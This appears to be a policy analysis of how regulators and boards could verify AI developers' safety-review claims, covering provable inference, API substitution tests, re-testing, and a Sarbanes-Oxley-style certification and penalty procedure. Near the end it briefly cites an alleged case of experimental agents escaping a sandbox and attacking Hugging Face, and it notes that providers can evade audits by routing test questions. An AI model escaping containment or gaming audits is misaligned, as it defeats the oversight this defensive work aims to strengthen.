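Anthropic has built a prototype provable inference system called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider could commit to a model and prove that each reply came from it. The company suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. No frontier developer has come closer to producing the records described here, but the published measurements are for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, not Claude. Pogorelec's *Anthropic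 open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model normally.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents the other system and compares the two.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
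| Size of a proof | About 18.8 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default; an optional check covers the whole reply more loosely | Every token of the reply, and where it stops |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. If C5 had only 32 billion parameters, proofs for all 100 million tokens of Corvane's biology test would cost about $1,560 at that rate and take one chip 26 days. A developer could afford that for a test before release, but could not afford to make every reply to a customer cost at least 40 times as much.

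Both systems' proofs also apply to a slightly altered copy of the model. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and how many requests it is handling. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so both systems first convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's converted model and the original agree on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions, though the converted versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests. If Corvane's review body approved the original C5, a proof about the converted copy would not quite show that customers were using the approved model. To show that, Corvane would have to serve the converted copy and have the review body test it.

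Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the conversion by recording the calculations that the real model makes and proving a random sample of them. If a share *σ* of the work is wrong, *k* random checks have a

1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ

chance of finding at least one error. With half the work wrong, ten checks would succeed 99.9% of the time. With 1% wrong, they would succeed less than 10% of the time. The default settings in *FlashProve-Next* guarantee detection only when at least half of the calculation or half of the tokens in a reply break the rules. Because each reply has its own proof, this is enough to catch a company that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It is not enough to catch one that uses the cheaper model for 49% of the tokens in every reply.

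### Statistical tests of the public interface

Secure hardware and proofs both need the developer's cooperation. Outsiders can instead send questions to the interface that customers use and check whether the replies look like those of the stated model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared replies from an interface with replies from a trusted copy. They used 25 prompts, which asked the model to continue passages from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten replies to each. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Let *s*(A, A) be the average similarity among the trusted replies, *s*(B, B) the average among the interface's replies, and *s*(A, B) the average between the two groups. The test calculates

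*D* = *s*(A, A) + *s*(B, B) − 2 × *s*(A, B).

If the same model wrote both groups, *D* should be close to zero. If the averages were 0.40, 0.42 and 0.35, *D* would be 0.12. To find out whether a value that large could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies into two random groups many times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large, the test flags the interface.

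With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting compressed or watermarked versions of a model. It also had a better than even chance of detecting further training, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Two extra weeks of training would probably change C5 far more than such a pass. Gao and colleagues also checked 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models and flagged 11, at less than $1 per audit. A flag meant the replies differed from those of Meta's published weights, but did not show that the provider intended to deceive anyone.

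A provider that expects such tests can often defeat them. Cai and colleagues found that the same test did no better than chance when a provider used a compressed version of the model for only 20% of replies. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model.

Later tests are better at finding partial substitution. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each reply would be if the stated model had written it. It adjusts for differences that affect all the replies, such as the provider's choice of temperature, which controls how random the replies are, and then counts the replies that still look out of place. With 200 requests, its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 honest interfaces. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 experiments.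 Two older tests, including model equality testing, detected nothing under the same conditions.

*API-TAIL* never detected the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, when it was substituted at a 10% rate, even with 400 requests. This failure matters for safety reviews because a developer that mixes an unreviewed version with a reviewed one is likely to be using similarly related versions. The method also needs a copy of the weights, which an outsider does not have for a closed model.

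*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model's identity using only its replies. The test asks the model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because each model's choices follow a stable and distinctive pattern. An audit asks five questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 earlier answers to each question from a trusted source. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

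For a closed model, the only source of trusted answers is usually the developer. An outside reviewer could solve this by collecting the answers herself during the safety review. While she has access to the approved C5, she asks each question 1,000 times and keeps the answers. After the release, she asks the same questions through an ordinary customer account. She should write her own questions and keep them secret so that Corvane cannot recognise them.

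A flag would not prove that Corvane had replaced the model. When Miao and colleagues told a DeepSeek model to give direct answers, or to reply in a particular format, the test flagged it at least 99% of the time, even though the model itself had not changed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that another test flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of small changes in temperature, but also 61% of changes in how much reasoning effort the same model used. Some of these flags are still useful for a safety review. The review body approved C5 with a particular system prompt, so if Corvane has changed the prompt, the reviewer has a good reason to ask whether anyone assessed the change.

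Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A reviewer who ran a daily test with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag an unchanged model about 18 times a year. If she acted only on two flags in a row, and the errors were independent, she would act on a false alarm about once a year.

### Repeating published tests

Anyone with access to a model can also repeat the tests in its system card and compare the scores. This check is easy to explain to a board or a court, but the scores can differ for innocent reasons.

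Chance is one of them. Suppose C5 scored 70% on a test of 200 questions, and an outsider repeats it with 200 new questions of the same kind. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 4.6 percentage points,

so even for an unchanged model, the scores could easily differ by nine points. With 2,000 questions in each run, a gap of more than about three points would be unusual.

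A model's score also depends on how the evaluator asks the questions and counts the answers. In the *Attestable Audits* experiment, the uncompressed Llama model scored 58.9% on a general-knowledge test, compared with a published score of 66.7%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to prompting, because the published test gave the model five worked examples first and theirs gave none. Their compressed model scored 51.4%, or 57.4% when they excluded answers their software could not read.

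A model may produce different text even when the questions and settings are the same. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several commercial interfaces and to their own copies of two models, with all randomness switched off. The outputs never matched exactly. The researchers suggest that differences in hardware and software caused this.

Matching test scores are weak evidence that two models are the same. One 72-billion-parameter model scored 86.83% on a mathematics test, and its compressed version scored 86.85%. A developer could therefore replace a model with a cheaper version without visibly changing its published scores.

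Dangerous abilities are especially hard to re-test from outside. Developers such as OpenAI measure them on a version that almost never refuses, while the public version may refuse most of the questions. A lower score from the public version could mean that its safeguards work and the developer exaggerated nothing, or that the developer released a different model. The reviewer would do better to rerun the test under the original settings, using the weights and test code whose hashes are in the review record, either in the developer's offices or on secure hardware.

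### Updates, filters and internal models

Developers change their products often, and a hash doesn't show whether a change is trivial or dangerous. Correcting a spelling mistake in C5's system prompt changes the prompt's hash as completely as rewriting the prompt would. The record should therefore have separate hashes for the weights, prompt, filters and tests. If only the prompt's hash has changed, an engineer can compare the two texts and decide whether the model needs another review. She should also log that decision and her reasons.

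Many safeguards are also outside the weights. A developer may filter questions and answers, limit how much each customer can ask, or suspend suspicious accounts. A hash of the filters' code alone would probably not have exposed the gap in Anthropic's biological filters, because a flag had switched them off. The record would have needed to cover the settings that determine which requests go through the filters.

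Secure hardware can help with this too. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) is about proving that a stated safeguard ran. If Corvane's servers attached such a proof to every reply, a customer's software could reject any reply that had skipped the biology filter. Testers would still have to check whether the filter catches dangerous questions, because the proof would not show that.

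Models that only employees use are the hardest to check, because outsiders cannot send them questions. A regulator could require the developer to run such models on secure hardware that loads only weights with an entry in the review log, much as the *Attestable Audits* design does for customers. The rule would have to exempt the many intermediate versions that training produces, until employees or AI agents start using one for other work. Even then, a developer could run an unlogged copy on ordinary chips. To find it, an inspector would need a list of all the developer's chips and independent records of what each one was running.

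## A verification procedure, tried on the known cases

A developer can pass any one of the checks described so far and still make a false claim about a review. A hash can match a record even if a tester invented the scores in it, and honest interviews with the biology team will not reveal a release the team never heard of. A regulator or board therefore needs several checks that depend on different people and systems.

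The closest published proposals contain many parts of the procedure below. Homewood and colleagues want a reviewer to test a random set of controls for each objective drawn from the safety framework. Brundage and colleagues propose four audit levels and, from the second upwards, would have auditors check that the audited model is the one in use. The procedure combines these checks with personal certification, from financial law, and graded penalties like the nuclear regulator's.

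### Nine steps

| Step | Who does it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register every release and significant internal use | Release engineers, with software that blocks any version without an entry | The release system |
| 2. Sign a review record giving the scope, model version, framework version, results, conditions and any dissent | Every member of the review body | All test runs and the settings of all safeguards |
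| 3. Certify the record | The chief executive and the head of safety testing | The full record, including dissents |
| 4. Match deployment logs with the register | An outside reviewer, monthly | Logs from the developer, its cloud companies and its partners |
| 5. Compare a sample of records with independent traces | The outside reviewer, quarterly | Door, calendar, message and compute logs |
| 6. Interview staff privately | The outside reviewer, quarterly | A full staff list, with no manager or company lawyer in the room |
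| 7. Run a protected reporting channel | The regulator, or a law firm that answers to a board committee | Authority to open any record |
| 8. Re-test the released model | A second technical team, after each major release or update | A customer account, plus the approved weights and test code on site |
| 9. Penalise false claims and give credit for prompt correction | The regulator; the board for pay and dismissals | The findings, and power to demand documents |

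Only the first three steps have to happen before a release. The others run afterwards, so they don't delay a launch.

Someone has to decide what counts as significant internal use. California already requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but lets them decide what "extensively" means. A register could use a more definite rule. For example, Corvane might have to enter a model once 25 employees use it for ordinary work, once it acts without a person approving each step, or whenever Corvane tests it with network access and its safeguards off.

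The monthly check should also cover computing power, because a model running on unlogged chips would be missing from the deployment logs. Suppose Corvane's bills and chip inventory show 10 million chip-hours for a month, and its registered models and training runs account for 9.2 million. The reviewer would ask about the other 800,000. Brundage and colleagues point out that a gap like this could mean the company doesn't understand its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditor.

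Management should not choose the reviewer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, took the choice of auditor away from executives at listed companies. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, describes how the act gave a committee of independent directors control of the relationship with the auditor. The act also made the lead audit partner rotate every five years and stopped audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

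A board committee could start most of this procedure by contract, without a new law. It could withhold bonuses and dismiss executives, though it could not fine the company. The six companies in the White House accord have said they will aim to convene such committees.

Outsiders may learn nothing from a board-run version. OpenAI's board already has a safety committee, which can request that the company delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, would not tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observed that AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A committee could keep its discussions confidential and still publish four numbers each quarter: releases, completed reviews, exemptions, and releases with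 neither a review nor an exemption.

### What an executive's signature adds

Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify that its filings contain no material misstatements or omissions. They also certify that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the audit committee about any serious weaknesses. Corvane's chief executive could make a similar statement about C5, certifying that:

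- she has read the review record, including the dissents;
- the weights in use are the ones that the record identifies;
- every condition of approval was in force on the day of release, according to a named engineer who checked;
- she has told the board committee about every required test that C5 failed or did not take.

The first item rules out deliberate ignorance as a defence, which the nuclear rule does not. Whoever runs the tests should provide the second signature. At OpenAI this might be the head of preparedness. The company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for that post in February 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

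Financial reporting improved after 2002. Restatements, or corrections to published accounts, rose at first and then fell. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who defends the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, attributes the rise to better audits and the fall to better controls. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Coates 2025), his testimony to Congress, also cites a 2005 survey in which 83% of finance chiefs at large companies agreed that the act had increased investor confidence, but only 33% agreed that it had reduced fraud. One study in the 2014 review found that auditors' share of detected fraud cases rose from 6% to 24%.

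It is much harder to show that the signatures caused any of this. The act applied to nearly all large listed companies at once, so researchers had no similar companies to compare them with, and stock exchanges changed their own rules at about the same time. The best comparison uses section 404, which requires an outside auditor to attest to a company's internal controls but exempts companies worth less than $75 million. Companies just above that threshold reported their earnings more conservatively than those just below it. Officers in both groups had to sign, so this is evidence for outside checks on controls.

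A certificate may even protect the person who signs it. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore found that after the act took effect, companies bound by section 404 became less likely to replace their chief executives following a restatement, while similar companies exempt from it became more likely to. Boards may have treated compliance as a sign that the company was basically sound. Even with a signed certificate, prosecutors have to prove what the signatory knew. Richard Scrushy of the health-care company HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

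Certification is therefore useful mainly because it produces a dated, specific statement by a named person. An AI developer's board should not accept certification in place of the later checks.

### Penalties and credit for correction

The penalty should depend on what the speaker knew and how quickly the company corrected the statement. If Corvane discovers an honest mistake, it should publish a correction within, say, ten working days and pay nothing. Carelessness should bring a fine and a re-test at Corvane's expense. For a deliberate falsehood, the regulator should also take the profit, bar the individuals responsible from certifying models, and require independent testing until the company's records are reliable again.

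The NRC already rewards this kind of behaviour. When it sets a civil penalty, it considers whether the company found the violation itself and whether the company fixed the problem promptly and thoroughly, and it can reduce the penalty to zero.

The discount has to be large if few false claims come to light. Suppose the fine for a careless false claim is *F*, the chance that someone else exposes it is *p*, and a company that reports itself pays *R*. A company that cares only about money will report itself if

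*R* < *p* × *F*.

If the fine is $20 million and the chance of exposure is 30%, staying silent costs a developer $6 million on average, so the reduced fine has to be below $6 million. If the chance is 10%, the reduced fine has to be below $2 million, a discount of more than 90%.

If the regulator also takes the profit, a company can lose more by reporting itself than by keeping quiet. Corvane earned an extra $28 million by launching C5 two weeks early. If it had to give that up when it reported itself, it would lose at least $28 million for certain. If it kept quiet, it would lose 0.3 × ($20 million + $28 million) = $14.4 million on average. The regulator should therefore let a company keep the profit when it corrects a mistake that nobody knew about at the time.

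Companies could abuse this by lying and then "discovering" the error just before a journalist publishes it. Credit should end as soon as an employee has reported the claim, the reviewer has asked for the relevant records, or a reporter has called. It should never cover an employee who knew the statement was false. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix some problems before auditors publish their results, but the published report should still mention any false statement the auditor found.

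If the procedure works, the number of corrections will probably rise in its first years, as restatements did. A regulator that treated the rise as evidence of more wrongdoing would teach companies to stop correcting their claims.

### The disputed cases at OpenAI

The next table uses the accusers' version of each allegation solely to test the procedure. Altman denies being dishonest, and OpenAI disputes the accusations about GPT-5.3-Codex and its monitoring.

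| Disputed claim | Step most likely to expose it | How soon | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 enhancements had approval | Signed review record | At the same board meeting | Each feature has its own entry, and directors ask to see it |
| Nothing to report about the test in India | Matching of deployment logs | Within about a month | Microsoft has agreed to hand over its logs |
| The legal department had exempted a model | Signed record, with a lawyer's name on any exemption | Before release | Nobody accepts a spoken exemption |
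| GPT-5.3-Codex complied with the framework | Written interpretation in the review record | Before release | Someone notices the ambiguity in time |
| OpenAI monitored its tests and ran them in secure environments | Comparison of test records with network logs | Within about three months | The register covers experiments as well as releases |

In the first case, three entries in a register would have shown only how many features had approval. Gupta reported that after Toner criticised Altman publicly, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that the outside review had concluded that the old board's decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". That reply concerns the directors' motives, which don't affect how many features had approval.

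In the India case, the procedure depends on a partner's cooperation. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation, says that OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. If so, someone at OpenAI knew about the plan beforehand and could have entered it in the register as unapproved, giving the directors a chance to learn about it before the launch. If nobody made that entry and Microsoft refused to share its logs, the procedure would have depended on an employee speaking up, which is how the directors actually found out.

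The procedure could have made Altman's remark to Murati about the legal department useless, because the release software would have required an exemption signed by a lawyer. Jason Kwon would then have had to sign or refuse, and the disagreement would have come out within days. But the procedure would not have recorded what Altman said, and Kwon's refusal would not have proved that Altman lied.

Directors need their own rule because they hear most assurances in meetings, where a false one leaves nothing to check unless the minutes cover it. Whenever an executive says that a model passed its review or did not need one, the minutes should give the number of the review record or state that the executive couldn't supply it.

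The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is the procedure's clearest failure. Logs and interviews can't settle what an ambiguous sentence means, and a reviewer might have missed the ambiguity before the release, as OpenAI apparently did when it wrote the rule. It would help to require a company to follow the stricter reading of an unclear rule until it adopts another reading in writing, before the next release. Courts often interpret unclear contracts against the side that drafted them, for a similar reason. But this default would settle only what the rule means, not whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy.

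A register limited to releases would have missed California's case, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. A reviewer comparing test records with network logs might have noticed the earlier escapes that the California Attorney General alleges, but quarterly checks could easily have come too late. It would be better to test the monitoring before dangerous experiments. An engineer could send a harmless program out of the sandbox and measure how long it takes for anyone to react.

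### The seven kinds of false claim

The same steps apply to the invented claims about C5.

| False claim | Step most likely to expose it | How soon | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review happened | Matching of deployment logs; independent traces if someone forged a record | A month if there is no record; much longer if there is | The logs are complete |
| No review was required | Signed exemption in the register | Before release | Someone measured C5 Mini's abilities |
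| The whole release had approval | Scope section of the review record | The same day | Directors read the record |
| The review covered this version | Comparison of hashes | The day of release | The hash belongs to the weights that testers actually used |
| The results were good | Comparison of the summary with test-run logs | The next quarterly sample that includes C5 | The system logs every run when it starts |
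| The conditions still hold | Monthly check of safeguard settings | By August, before the sales team's claim in September | The record lists conditions that someone can check |
| The rule never applied | Written interpretation in the review record | Before release | The reviewer asked what "major" meant |

The procedure works best against careless companies. Most of the claims in the table fail quickly because somebody forgot a step, trusted a colleague or used the wrong file. A forged record is much harder to detect, especially if everyone who signed it was involved.

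Suppose all five members of Corvane's review body sign a false record. If each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A reviewer who samples ten of the 60 records has a one-in-six chance of including the false one. If comparison with independent traces exposes half of the false records examined, one round of sampling has only about an 8% chance of discovering it. Together, the two routes give about a 46% chance of discovery.

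Even that may be optimistic, because the five probably wouldn't decide independently. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which groups became more willing to act dishonestly when they shared a reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rising company valuation could have the same effect. At least one signatory should therefore have no shares in the developer and no bonus that depends on the launch.

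### What the procedure would cost

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives some idea of the expense. According to one estimate in Coates and Srinivasan's review, companies in the Fortune 1000 spent an average of $5.9 million each on section 404 in its first year. Similar surveys found that costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year. At Corvane, $5.9 million equals about three days of the extra profit from an early launch. The burden was heavier for small companies relative to their size. For those just above the $75 million line, the requirement raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million. A small AI developer should start with the register and the signed record and leave out the quarterly sampling.

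Delays could cost Corvane more than the fees. If writing and signing the record delayed each of six launches a year by two days, at $2 million a day, Corvane would lose $24 million a year. It could avoid most of this loss by filling in the record while the tests are running, so that only the decision and signatures remain at the end.

Paperwork can also take time away from testing. At first, auditors met the requirements of section 404 with long, detailed walk-throughs of each company's procedures. In 2007 their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, let them focus on the main risks and use other methods. Most respondents to a large government survey said the changes cut their costs by at least 25% a year. AI reviewers could likewise spend most of their time on the few models with the most dangerous abilities and do little more than match log entries for the rest.

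A subtler risk is that a company makes its records accurate by changing what it does. After 2002, companies relied less on accounting choices to make their earnings look better and more on real business decisions, such as cutting discretionary spending. Corvane might similarly stop running tests that it expects C5 to fail, or split one large update into several that each fall below the review threshold, and its records would still be true. The review record should therefore list every test the framework requires and show which ones were not run, and the reviewer should add up small updates when applying the review threshold.

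Critics of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act predicted a "litigation time bomb". Securities lawsuits increased between 2002 and 2004 but soon fell back to their earlier level, with no change in the law to explain the drop. Critics also feared that executives would take fewer risks. Investment by American companies declined, but it declined just as much at companies exempt from section 404, and the trend had begun by 1999.

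This is reassuring, but AI developers may have more reason to worry about lawsuits, since California has already quoted OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Their lawyers may want every review record written in careful, empty prose. The form can make that harder by having fields for dates, names, version identifiers and scores instead of descriptions.

The most damaging response would be for staff to stop writing things down. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees who expect a reviewer to read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed wrote that its handling of the matter had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", though OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. Nobody has measured how common such silence is at AI developers. The nuclear industry deals with the problem by keeping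 the discussions and results of its international peer reviews confidential, which may encourage candour but leaves the public with little information.

A developer could instead separate the facts of a review from the interview notes. The facts would go into the signed record, which the regulator can always open. The reviewer would keep the notes private and never identify a source to management. Members of the review body should be able to record a dissent without having to defend it to the executive who wants the launch. If 60 reviews in a row contain no dissent, the reviewer should ask each member privately whether they ever disagreed and, if so, why they didn't write it down.
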